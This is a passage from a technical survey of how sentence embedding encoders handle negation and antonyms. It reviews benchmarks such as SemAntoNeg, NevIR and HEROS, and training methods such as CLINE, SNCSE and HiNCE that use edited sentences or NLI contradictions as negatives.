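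Frias then tried to repair the check. Replacing the encoder with mxbai gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the original set of edits and 0.433 on a second set written in a separate session. Adding word overlap as an input gave 0.750 on the original set but only 0.533 on the second. The relation between wording and meaning had changed, with faithful rewrites having overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the original set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. An NLI model that reads both texts together also did worse on the second set, with its AUROC falling from 0.831 to 0.533. The second set contained only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, so these results can't rule out a modest improvement.

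### An earlier test with antonyms and negation

The overlap confound is also present in SemAntoNeg, a test suite of 3,152 items that Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) introduced in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*. Each item has a sentence and three candidates, and the encoder has to place the correct paraphrase closest to the sentence. For "I'm guilty", the correct paraphrase is "I'm not innocent", and the other two candidates are "I'm innocent" and "I'm not guilty".

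The correct answer always requires two changes, an antonym and an added or removed "not", while each wrong answer requires only one. An encoder that relies on word overlap will nearly always choose a wrong answer and score far below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then the most downloaded in a popular library, scored 1.9 per cent. A larger one, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 31.9 per cent.

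Encoders trained on NLI pairs scored between 66.6 and 93.6 per cent. They could evidently recognize that "not innocent" is close to "guilty", even though word overlap favoured the wrong answers. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that NLI data contain more negation than other training data, but they compared existing encoders and did not test this separately. Encoders trained for paraphrase detection varied much more, with most scoring between 19 and 80 per cent.

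Some of the correct answers in SemAntoNeg are only approximately right. For "That is good", the answer is "That is not bad", although something can be neither good nor bad. It is still the best choice, because the other two candidates, "That is bad" and "That is not good", contradict the sentence. SemAntoNeg is designed to penalize encoders that depend on wording. A low score shows that an encoder gave more weight to wording than to meaning, but the encoder may still have captured some of the meaning.

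### NevIR, a negation test for search

NevIR tests whether search systems take negation into account. Each item has two nearly identical documents and two questions. For example, one document might say that a committee approved a plan and the other that it did not. Each question fits one of the documents better, and the system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. People score 100 per cent, and random ranking scores 25 per cent because it has a 50 per cent chance of being right on each question.

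An encoder that ignored negation completely would score close to 0, because it would tend to prefer the same document for both questions. A score below 25 per cent, the level expected from random ranking, therefore doesn't mean that an encoder systematically reverses the meaning. In the original *NevIR* (2023) experiments, all systems that embedded questions and documents separately did worse than random ranking, and cross-encoders did best.

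van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated those experiments and added newer systems. The table gives some of their results.

| System | How it compares question and document | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight | 2.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | one embedding each | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | one embedding each | 22.6% |
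| GritLM-7B | one embedding each | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | reads question and document together | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | reads question and document together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | reads the question and both documents together | 77.3% |

Most of the single-embedding systems scored between 6.5 and 22.6 per cent. Van den Elsen and colleagues mention that GritLM may lead because it also learned to generate text. Network size doesn't explain the lead, since RepLlama, an encoder with about as many parameters, scored only 13.0 per cent. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports a similar range for four models, from 8.1 to 40.6 per cent.

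Newer figures are not much better. *NSFL* (2026) gives 25.6 per cent for BGE-Large-v1.5, 19.1 for E5-base-v2 and 11.7 for a version of E5 trained on queries that combine several conditions. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combined two kinds of learned search with a keyword search, using NevIR's documents. The system ranked the right document above its counterpart for 52.3 per cent of the questions, but got both questions right for only 10.8 per cent of the pairs. If its successes on the two questions had been independent, it would have got both right for about 27 per cent of the pairs, so it must often have preferred the same document for both.

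Re-ranking the top 20 results with a cross-encoder raised the score for pairs to 43.4 per cent, and re-ranking them with the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 59.0 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because Bian and colleagues counted only pairs whose documents the search had retrieved. Reading a question and a document together helps, but Qwen still gave both documents the same grade for 27 per cent of the questions. This was usually the top grade, which means that the document explicitly satisfied every condition.

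NevIR tests more than negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) classifies the 225 pairs in its validation set and finds no negation in 31 of them. Another 79 negate a whole sentence, 54 use a prefix or suffix (as in "unlocked"), and 44 express the negation indirectly. The systems did better on negated sentences than on the other two kinds of negation. Some items also require general knowledge. GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on a question about whether an event was officially organized, which required connecting "official" with a formal rather than an informal exhibition.

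Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned a single-embedding encoder on NevIR's training set, which has only 948 pairs, and its score on NevIR's test rose from 11.1 to 50.1 per cent. Using one vector per text therefore does not limit an encoder to the low initial score. But the encoder became much worse at ordinary search. Its score on MS MARCO, the collection of Bing questions, fell to 0.06, where 1 means that the right passage always comes first. Stopping training at a point that balanced both tests kept this score at 0.20 and still gave 48.9 per cent on NevIR.

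The improvement also did not carry over to ExcluIR, a test with questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned four types of system, and only the cross-encoder improved on both tests after training on one. The single-embedding encoder may have learned patterns specific to NevIR instead of how negation works in general.

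### How far does "embeddings cannot see negation" hold?

Embeddings do contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines encoders that place images and text in one space, and subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for a range of concepts. The differences averaged 31 per cent of an embedding's length and pointed in similar directions across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking images along this shared direction separated those without the concept from those with it, with an AUROC of 0.70. The exact figures may not apply to sentence encoders, because the test used short phrases and encoders trained on captions.

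A difference of this size is easy to miss in a cosine. Two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart have a cosine of about 0.95, because 0.31² = 2 − 2cos. A program that uses only this score would treat the two texts as near-duplicates, even though adding "not" has moved the embedding in a consistent direction.

The NevIR results in *NSFL* show that such information can be useful for sentences as well. When a question contains a negation, the method also encodes the version without it and calculates a new score for each document:

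new score = 2 × (score with negation) − (score without negation)

Taking twice a document's score for the negated question and subtracting its score for the original question doubles the effect of adding the negation. Suppose a document reporting an approval scores 0.90 for "Which committee approved the plan?" and 0.88 for the negated question, while a document reporting no approval scores 0.87 for both. The ordinary score ranks the approval first for both questions. For the negated question, the new scores are 2 × 0.88 − 0.90 = 0.86 for the approval and 2 × 0.87 − 0.87 = 0.87 for the other document, which now ranks first.

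This adjustment raised BGE-Large's score on NevIR from 25.6 to 50.8 per cent and E5-base's from 19.1 to 43.8, without further training. The method only works if we know which question is negated and have the other version to compare it with, which an ordinary search doesn't provide. Still, the gain shows that the embeddings contain some information about negation.

The claim is closer to the truth for the plain cosine, which most programs use. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also concludes that general-purpose embeddings capture negation only to a limited extent. Even bge and mxbai, which detected most reversals when word overlap was equal, would often fail with ordinary text, because people who restate a sentence rarely keep three-quarters of its words. In Frias's tests, a one-word reversal nearly always scored higher than a complete rewording.

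## Can opposites be made by editing words?

A program can make negatives from many sentences by swapping a word for its antonym or adding "not". Training on these negatives makes an encoder better at detecting the same kind of edit. There is much less evidence that the encoder learns to detect reversals of meaning in general. Many of the edited sentences also don't contradict the originals.

### Training a model to ignore small edits

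BERT correctly labels the film review "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" as negative. Wang, Ding and colleagues, who developed CLINE, found that BERT's label switched to positive when they replaced "ultimately" with "lastly", which barely changes the meaning. The label stayed negative when they replaced "unsatisfying" with "satisfying".

The usual remedy for the first error is adversarial training, which changes the training examples slightly and keeps their labels. To test whether this makes the second error worse, CLINE's pilot experiment applied FreeLB, an adversarial training method, to BERT and to RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design. One test set contained attacks that replace important words with similar ones without changing the right answer, and the other contained edits that do change it. The table gives accuracy before and after adversarial training, for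 judging film reviews (IMDb) and for labelling SNLI's sentence pairs.

| Model and task | Edits that keep the meaning | Edits that change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 88.7 → 91.9 | 89.8 → 87.7 |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6 → 56.1 | 73.0 → 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 93.9 → 95.2 | 93.0 → 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1 → 58.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 |

Every row shows a loss, and it makes sense that a model trained to ignore small edits would also ignore some that matter. But the losses are small. If the IMDb test used the standard set of 488 edited reviews, BERT classified about ten fewer correctly and RoBERTa two fewer.

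### Contrast sets

Tests of meaning-changing edits often use contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set for a test example x with the right answer y is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, usually with y′ ≠ y

where d measures the distance between two examples and ε is a small limit. In practice, Gardner and colleagues had experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every example right, including the original.

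One of the ten contrast sets comes from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of debate claims and arguments. The task is to decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. Annotators changed "Should we live in space?" to "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" An argument that space is the next frontier supports the first claim and opposes the second. A model that ignored the edit would give the same answer for both claims and get one right, so it would score 50 per cent on accuracy and 0 on consistency.

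An annotator needed about a minute to negate a claim, and two others spent a minute each checking the new label. At one minute per sentence, negating the million Wikipedia sentences that SimCSE trains on would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Gardner and colleagues doubted that rules could replace annotators, because a rule that reliably changes the right answer usually requires a model that can already do the task.

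### How CLINE edits a sentence

CLINE relies on the WordNet database instead of on such a model. It takes text from books and Wikipedia and makes two edited versions of each passage:

1. A language-processing program called spaCy finds the verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs.
2. For the positive, CLINE replaces about 40 per cent of the tokens with synonyms, hypernyms (more general words, such as "bird" for "penguin") or other inflections of the same word.
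3. For the negative, it replaces about 20 per cent of the tokens with antonyms or random words. In one example, a "fictional" superhero becomes a "real-life" one.

The positive therefore shares fewer words with the original than the negative does. In a passage of 20 different words, the positive keeps about 12 and the negative about 16, so an encoder that only counted shared words would rate the negative as more similar to the original. In SimCSE, the positive is an exact copy of the original, so counting shared words is enough to find it.

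CLINE trains the network with three losses at once. Masked language modelling hides random tokens and trains the network to predict them, as in BERT's original training. Replaced-token detection trains a classifier to predict, for every token in the two edited versions, whether the program replaced it. The third loss is contrastive:

L = −log( exp(h·h_syn) / (exp(h·h_syn) + exp(h·h_ant)) )

Here h, h_syn and h_ant are the CLS vectors of the original, the positive and the negative. The total is a weighted sum of the three losses, and the network learns the weights during training. As with InfoNCE, only the difference between the two scores matters:

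L = log(1 + exp(h·h_ant − h·h_syn))

If the two dot products are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It rises to 1.31 if the negative's dot product is larger by 1, and falls to 0.31 if the positive's is larger by 1.

Unlike the usual InfoNCE loss, CLINE's loss has no temperature and uses plain dot products, so the network can also lower it by lengthening its vectors. It also has exactly one negative per anchor, so nothing in it pushes apart sentences on unrelated topics, such as whales and committees. CLINE is therefore mainly a way to prepare a network for further training on a specific task. Wang, Ding and colleagues applied it to an already trained RoBERTa for 30,000 steps of 256 passages each, then fine-tuned the result on each classification task.

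### How much CLINE helped

CLINE had the highest contrast consistency on all four tests:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | CLINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 82.4 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| PERSPECTRUM (claims and arguments) | 57.6 | 65.0 | 72.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 36.1 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| SNLI (photo captions) | 65.1 | 67.8 | 69.2 |

The gain on PERSPECTRUM amounts to about 16 of its 217 pairs. Accuracy rose much less, by 1.0 point on the original claims and 1.4 on the edited ones. The difference between these gains is informative, because a model that gives the same answer to a claim and its negation normally gets exactly one of them right. The share of pairs where this happens is

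accuracy on originals + accuracy on edited claims − 2 × consistency

Negation made no difference to RoBERTa's answer for 80.6 + 78.8 − 130.0 = 29.4 per cent of claims. For CLINE, the share was 81.6 + 80.2 − 144.4 = 17.4 per cent.

The edited negatives helped most when labelled data was scarce. With 1 per cent of PERSPECTRUM's training set, CLINE's consistency was 33.6. When Wang, Ding and colleagues replaced the edited negatives with random sentences, it fell to 14.7, close to plain RoBERTa's 13.8. By the formula above, the version with random negatives gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 83 per cent of the time, and full CLINE still did so 65 per cent of the time. With all the training data, the advantage of the edited negatives shrank from 18.9 points to 6.3. On BoolQ, the advantage was under 4 points with either amount of training data.

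These scores are probably too high, because Wang, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned each model at five learning rates and kept the version that did best on the contrast test set, when they should have chosen it using separate data. They treated all the models the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour CLINE, but on a test of 217 pairs a lucky run can noticeably raise a score. The starting model and the fine-tuning also matter a lot. Gardner and colleagues had reported a consistency of 78.8 on PERSPECTRUM for a RoBERTa model without CLINE, higher than CLINE's 72.2.

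### Random words and the antonym test

CLINE could turn "The committee approved the plan" into "The committee rejected the plan", but also into "The giraffe approved the plan". The giraffe sentence is odd, but it doesn't contradict the original. Most nouns have no antonym, so many of the replacements are probably random words. An encoder could reject many of these negatives by detecting a word that doesn't fit, which replaced-token detection also trains it to do.

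The positives can also be wrong. "There are no penguins here" doesn't mean that there are no birds here. *ALEE* (2026), a multilingual test of embeddings, counts replacing "penguin" with "bird" as a change of meaning, but CLINE treats such a replacement as a positive.

Wang, Ding and colleagues tested the embeddings directly by making two versions of each of 9,626 sentences from film reviews. They used WordNet to replace one word with a synonym in the first version and with an antonym in the second. They then counted how often the original was closer to the synonym version than to the antonym version. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Because each version changes only one word, unequal word overlap can't explain a low score.

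| Network and pooling | Before CLINE | After CLINE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | 42.4 | 58.0 |
| BERT, mean | 45.2 | 59.2 |
| RoBERTa, mean | 42.5 | 42.8 |

BERT moved from below chance to somewhat above it, while RoBERTa hardly changed. This complicates the case for CLINE, because the good results on contrast sets came from the RoBERTa version, which still placed the antonym sentence closer more often than not after training. Fine-tuning can evidently use information about a reversal in meaning that cosine similarity doesn't reflect. Wang, Ding and colleagues speculate that BERT benefited more because it was undertrained or because its original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another.

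The figures are also on the high side, since each is the best result from any of the network's 12 layers. The test swaps words using WordNet, the same database used for the training data. BERT's improvement is therefore good evidence that it learned about WordNet's antonyms, but weak evidence that it would notice a reversal worded differently.

### Negations as soft negatives

SNCSE, from 2022, avoids random words by using only explicit negation. Its program parses the sentence with spaCy, finds the main verb and applies grammar rules. "Tom and Jerry became good friends" becomes "Tom and Jerry did not become good friends". Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately left out antonyms, so the program would not produce "Tom and Jerry became bad friends".

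SNCSE uses InfoNCE for the positives and random negatives but handles the negated sentence with a separate loss. If s₊ is the positive's cosine with the anchor and s_neg is the negated sentence's, then

Δ = s_neg − s₊

L_margin = max(0, Δ + 0.1) + max(0, −Δ − 0.3)

The margin loss is 0 whenever the negated sentence scores between 0.1 and 0.3 below the positive. If the positive scores 1.0, a negated sentence at 0.93 gives a loss of 0.03, and training pushes it away. At 0.80 the loss is 0. At 0.60 it is 0.10, and training pulls the negated sentence back towards the anchor. Wang, Li and colleagues call the negated sentences soft negatives. They don't compare soft negatives with random negatives, because it isn't clear which should be closer to the anchor.

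SNCSE pushes on negated sentences much more weakly than InfoNCE does. It multiplies the margin loss by 0.001 for BERT, so the force on a negated sentence outside the permitted range is 0.001. In the earlier example with 63 random negatives, the force from InfoNCE was about 4.0.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether the softness matters by giving the negated sentences four different roles in training. The table shows BERT's average score on the seven STS tests.

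| Role of the negated sentence | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| Not used | 78.21 |
| Ordinary negative in InfoNCE | 74.37 |
| Positive | 77.11 |
| Soft negative | 78.97 |

Treating "did not become friends" as having the same meaning as "became friends" lowered the STS score less than treating it as an ordinary negative. The two phrases have opposite meanings, but STS tests penalize an encoder for placing opposites too far apart. The score of 74.37 with ordinary negatives therefore doesn't show that the encoder became worse at recognizing opposites, and it may even have become better. Removing the upper limit of 0.3 from the margin loss also lowered the STS score.

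### Where SNCSE's gain comes from

Adding soft negatives raised the average by 0.76 points, mostly because the SICK score rose from 70.64 to 74.77. The other six tests improved by only 0.19 points on average. SICK also accounts for most of the gain with the larger BERT and about half of the gain with the two sizes of RoBERTa. In many of SICK's contradictions, one sentence is a copy of the other with a negation added, like the pairs that SNCSE's rules produce. SNCSE's margins also place the negated sentence about as close to the original as SICK's raters did.

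SNCSE's lead over SimCSE is larger, at 2.72 points, but most of it doesn't come from negation. Without the margin loss, SNCSE still scored 78.21, compared with SimCSE's 76.25. One other difference between the two is that SNCSE puts each sentence into a prompt with a blank and uses the blank's vector as the embedding.

Wang, Li and colleagues also took 5,000 sentences from the STS tests and measured the cosine between each sentence and its negation, and between each sentence and another chosen at random. The table gives the most common score in each case.

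| Encoder | Sentence and its negation | Sentence and a random one |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| SNCSE without the margin loss | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| SNCSE | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The margin loss lowered SNCSE's score for negations by 0.08 to 0.90, only 0.03 below SimCSE's. That score is right at the edge of the range the loss permits, where the loss stops lowering it. Without the margin loss, SNCSE beat SimCSE by almost two points on STS even though it separated negations less well, so a higher STS average is poor evidence that an encoder has become more sensitive to reversed meanings.

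The same rules made the negations for this measurement and for training, so it can't show whether SNCSE learned about opposites in general. SNCSE's largest errors suggest that it didn't. When SICK's 4,927 test pairs are ranked from least to most similar, human raters placed "Ferrets are climbing up a shelf" and "Ferrets are climbing down from a shelf" 1,129th, while SNCSE placed them 4,615th. It made a similar mistake with a person kicking a monkey and a monkey kicking a person. In another STS test, with 3,750 pairs, the raters ranked a sentence opposing the death penalty and one supporting it 636th, while SNCSE ranked them 3,475th. These are the worst cases, so they don't give an error rate, but they involve antonyms and word order, which SNCSE never trained on.

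### Replacing words with a language model's predictions

Inserting "not" always changes a sentence in much the same way. Wang, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Syntactically Aligned Negative Samples*, argue that this teaches an encoder little about the subtler ways wording affects meaning. Their program hides some words, has a BERT-like model fill the gaps, and repeats this several times. It hides nouns and verbs most often because they contribute most to meaning. For example, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" becomes "The big brown cat flew over the rushing water".

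The edited sentence has the same structure as the original and a different meaning, but both can be true. The same goes for another example, in which a wife who moved to Australia in 1956 with a daughter becomes a couple who moved to London in 2013 with their son. These sentences may be hard negatives, but they aren't opposites. The method also fails on short texts. It turned "Stafford acting General Secretary." into a few punctuation marks and a letter.

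Wang, Zhi and colleagues add these negatives to the loss with a temperature of their own, and call the result Hierarchical-InfoNCE, or HiNCE. The total in the softmax becomes

Z = Σ exp(s/τ₁) + Σ exp(s′/τ₂)

where s runs over the positive and the random negatives, and s′ over the edited ones. STS scores improved as τ₂ rose from 0.05 and levelled off from about 0.08.

Raising τ₂ alone reduces the edited negatives' influence on the loss, because the positive's term keeps the low temperature. In the earlier example of one close negative among 63 random ones, raising τ₂ from 0.05 to 0.08 cuts the close negative's share of the softmax from 19.8 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. So HiNCE seems to work largely by stopping the edited negatives from dominating the loss, much as SNCSE does with its small weight.

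Another experiment supports this interpretation. On the STS-B development set, an encoder trained on model-written examples scored 84.99. Using the edited sentences as ordinary hard negatives lowered the score to 83.07, while adding them through HiNCE raised it to 85.83.

The gains across the seven STS tests are small. In single runs, SimCSE on BERT rose from 76.64 to 77.05 and SNCSE from 78.65 to 79.13. Wang, Zhi and colleagues had retrained these baselines, and SNCSE's gain shrinks from 0.48 to 0.16 when compared with its original score of 78.97. The largest gain, from 76.38 to 78.45 for SimCSE on the larger BERT, shrinks to 0.04 when compared with the 78.41 that the SNCSE paper lists for the same encoder. Wang, Zhi and colleagues also did not test directly with opposites. Their check for feature suppression used 1,900 pairs with similar meanings and few shared words, which tests whether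 an encoder recognizes paraphrases.

### Learning the edit instead of the meaning

Edited negatives had a much larger effect in an experiment with dictionary definitions. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to place a term close to its definition. They used five rules to make negatives, including swapping a word for its WordNet antonym, inserting "not" after the first verb and substituting the definition of a different kind of thing. A separate loss trained the encoders to classify each edited definition as not matching the term.

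The table compares two encoders that differ only in whether training included these negatives. The first three rows give the AUROC for telling correct definitions from edited ones. The last row gives the share of terms whose definition was among the top ten search results.

| Test | Without edited negatives | With edited negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" inserted | 0.528 | 0.984 |
| Antonym swapped in | 0.946 | 0.964 |
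| Definition of another kind of thing | 0.472 | 0.976 |
| Finding the definition | 0.657 | 0.651 |

The encoder went from near guessing to almost perfect at detecting negated definitions, and its search performance hardly changed. So an encoder can become sensitive to an edit and still find the right text, although this one did get somewhat worse at finding paraphrases of noun phrases (from 0.655 to 0.623).

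But Mohr and colleagues used the same five rules for training and testing. Dictionaries mostly define things by what they are, so an encoder could reach a score like 0.984 by rating any definition that contains "not" low. Such an encoder would wrongly reject "a man who is not married" as a definition of "bachelor". The randomly altered sentences in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* have as many inserted tokens as the negated ones, so they control for the size of the edit, but they wouldn't reveal whether an encoder simply penalizes "not".

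The choice of loss also mattered. When Mohr and colleagues added the edited definitions to InfoNCE as extra negatives, the AUROC for negated definitions was 0.798, compared with 0.980 for an otherwise identical encoder trained with the separate loss. Search improved slightly, from 0.654 to 0.666. They attribute the lower AUROC to the other negatives in the batch diluting the signal. But each batch had only 16 examples, so another explanation seems at least as likely. InfoNCE only requires a negated definition to score below the correct one for the same term, whereas the AUROC compares scores across all terms. An encoder can therefore rank every pair correctly and still have no single cutoff score that separates matching from non-matching definitions.

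### Sentences that rules cannot edit

Editing rules only work on sentences that contain something they can change. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a program that falsifies passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation, as in the claim that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President". Many of the sentences contained no number or no name from the program's list, so the experimenters recorded which passages the program had actually changed.

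Even when a rule applies, the result may not be a clear opposite. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses rules to build pairs of questions with and without negation. It leaves out questions where it is unclear what the negation would apply to, where the rules don't cover the grammar, or where a conjunction would require rewriting the whole task. It then checks the remaining pairs for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applies to the intended part.

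An unchanged sentence used as a negative is a false negative, and a badly placed "not" may leave the main claim intact. Filtering removes many of these errors from the training data, but it also raises the share of simple sentences. An encoder trained on the filtered data would get few examples like "Every member approved the plan, although the mayor opposed it", where the choice of edit matters most.

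Editing a representation of a sentence's meaning avoids some of the grammatical problems. *ALEE* converts each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom. It can then mark a verb as negated, swap the doer and the target of an action, or replace a concept with its antonym. The new sentence isn't always an opposite, however, because a sentence and its role-swapped version can both be true.

### Which forms of negation teach the most?

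SNCSE's rules only produce negations with words like "not", and these may not be the best choice. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) compared three forms of negation: single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and affixes, as in "uncomfortable" and "careless". They collected 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia, with equal numbers for each form. The training task was to predict from one sentence whether the next one contains a negation.

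They then fine-tuned the networks on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations. The table gives the accuracy after each kind of extra training.

| Extra training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 54.1 |
| Affixes | 50.1 | 68.0 |
| Single words | 48.3 | 65.2 |
| Phrases | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Sentence pairs without negation | 46.0 | 63.9 |

Affixal negation helped both networks most, perhaps because its examples were more varied. They covered 167 different words, while "not" alone made up 42 per cent of the single-word examples. To test this, Tan and Blanco repeated the training with six words or phrases of each form and the same number of examples for each. Affixes still helped most, but RoBERTa's scores were now almost equal, at 66.4 for affixes, 66.1 for single words and 65.8 for phrases. For BERT, affixes' lead over single words grew from 1.8 points to 3.6.

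The last row of the table shows a control in which the networks were trained to predict whether one sentence follows another in text without negation. This training didn't help BERT, but it raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 13.9 from training on affixes. Most of RoBERTa's improvement may therefore have little to do with negation, although Tan and Blanco conclude that such generic training doesn't help.

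Training with affixes also gave both networks their best scores on a version of NevIR in which the model chooses between two documents. BERT's score rose from 69.7 to 72.0 and RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 77.4. But the same training lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4 to 61.7 on a set of inference problems about what a negation applies to.

These results are at most a hint about how to make opposites for contrastive training, since the networks never compared a sentence with its negated version. They suggest including pairs such as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" as well as sentences with "not". Such pairs are often only contraries, but those would still work as opposites. A program would have to avoid words like "invaluable", which has a negative prefix but means "very valuable".

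## Do contradictions written by people work as negatives?

Contradictions written by people work as negatives. Adding them to the training data raises STS scores slightly, and encoders trained on NLI data react much more strongly to negation and antonyms. But many of them describe a different event instead of reversing the original sentence's meaning, and some have a style that identifies them as contradictions.

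### How people wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

SNLI's premises come from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photos. Bowman and colleagues showed the captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 crowdworkers. For each caption, a worker wrote one true, one possibly true and one false alternative caption. The new captions averaged 8.3 tokens, compared with 14.1 for the originals. Williams and colleagues adapted the procedure to the more varied texts in MultiNLI, adjusting the instructions in pilot rounds.

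Each premise therefore already has a positive and a negative. For "The committee approved the plan", a worker might write "The committee made a decision" as the true sentence and "The committee rejected the plan" as the false one.

To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of SNLI's pairs. The majority agreed with the writer's label in 91.2 per cent of cases. Agreement was highest for contradictions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for entailments and 0.60 for neutral pairs. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Williams and colleagues report almost the same agreement for MultiNLI.

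### The supervised SimCSE loss

The supervised version of SimCSE uses the premise as the anchor, the entailment as the positive and the contradiction as a hard negative. For a batch of N such triples, the loss for premise i is

Lᵢ = −log( exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ] )

- hᵢ is the embedding of premise i.
- hⱼ⁺ and hⱼ⁻ are the embeddings of the entailment and the contradiction written for premise j.
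- sim is the cosine similarity, and Σⱼ adds up the terms for all N triples.

With N triples in a batch, the denominator has 2N terms, one of which is for the positive. When N is 512, each anchor has 1,023 negatives: its own contradiction, 511 contradictions of other premises and 511 entailments of other premises. If a premise has several contradictions, the program uses only one, and Gao and colleagues found no difference when they used more.

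### What the contradictions add on STS

The table gives scores from 2021 on the development part of STS-B, for encoders that start from BERT.

| Positives | Hard negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments | none | 84.9 |
| Entailments | contradictions | 86.2 |
| Entailments | contradictions and neutral sentences | 85.3 |
| Neutral sentences | none | 82.9 |
| Contradictions | none | 77.6 |

Using contradictions as negatives adds 1.3 points. Switching from dropout copies to entailments as positives had already added 2.4, so the entailments account for more of the improvement over label-free SimCSE. Adding neutral sentences as negatives undoes most of the gain from contradictions, probably because many of them are quite similar to the premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could easily describe the same photo as "Two dogs are running through a field", and STS raters would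 rate the pair as somewhat similar.

Gao and colleagues also tried multiplying the term for the anchor's own contradiction by a weight α. The score was 86.1 with a weight of 0.5 and 86.2 with weights of 1 and 2. The formula suggests why the weight mattered so little:

α · exp(s/τ) = exp((s + τ log α)/τ)

At a temperature of 0.05, doubling the weight has the same effect on the loss as raising the contradiction's cosine by 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.035. The encoder can cancel this by moving the contradiction slightly further away.

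The encoder in the last row of the table learned to pull "The pets are sitting on a couch" towards "Two dogs are running through a field", yet it scored 77.6, only 7.3 points less than the one trained on entailments. A false caption usually keeps some of the people, animals or objects in the true one, so the two sentences share a topic, and STS-B scores evidently depend heavily on shared topic. Some of the 77.6 must also come from the random negatives, which spread the embeddings out whatever the positives are. SimCSE without dropout, where the positives provide no training signal, reached 71.1, although it was trained on Wikipedia sentences.

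*On the Language Encoder of Contrastive Cross-modal Models* (2023) compares training image-and-text encoders on labelled NLI pairs with label-free SimCSE training on the same sentences. The labelled pairs gave better results on SentEval, a set of sentence classification tasks. Because the sentences were the same, their resemblance to the test sentences can't explain the difference, so the relation between the paired sentences matters. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the contradictions from that of the entailments.

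### Better at noticing negation and antonyms

*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tests reversed meanings directly. Its dataset contains six altered versions of each of 1,000 Reddit sentences. Four versions replace one word with a synonym, an antonym, a typo or a random word suggested by BERT. The other two add or remove a "not" in different places. The researchers chose the synonyms and antonyms by hand, which took 72 hours. Synonym and antonym replacements both change about one word, which avoids the overlap confound.

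One study tested 60 encoders, adjusting each one's cosine scores for its average on random pairs. Most encoders trained without labels gave negated sentences high scores, sometimes higher than sentences in which a word was replaced by a synonym. Further training on NLI data significantly lowered the scores for negations and antonyms and raised those for synonyms. Encoders trained only on questions and answers remained insensitive to negation, presumably because an answer and its negation can both respond to the same question.

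This is good evidence that NLI training helps encoders detect reversals. Chiang and colleagues attribute the change to the contradictions, which is plausible, but they didn't test encoders trained on entailments alone.

The effect also seems to depend on how much of the training data comes from NLI. In one group of encoders trained on 1.17 billion sentence pairs, only 0.24 per cent of them from NLI, most rated a negated sentence as more similar to the original than a version with a synonym. The problem doesn't show in STS scores. One encoder from this group averaged 81.07 on STS and another, trained on a paraphrase collection that included NLI, averaged 81.12, but only the second gave negated sentences low similarity scores.

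### Many contradictions describe a different event

Bowman and colleagues give "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" as an example of a contradiction in SNLI. All five annotators agreed on the label, because one photo can't show both. But the sentences are about different events and, as with the sunken boat, conflict only if we assume they describe the same scene.

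Bowman and colleagues knew that assuming any two sentences describe the same event has odd consequences outside photo captions. For example, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". An encoder in contrastive training receives only the sentences, with no indication that they are supposed to describe the same photo.

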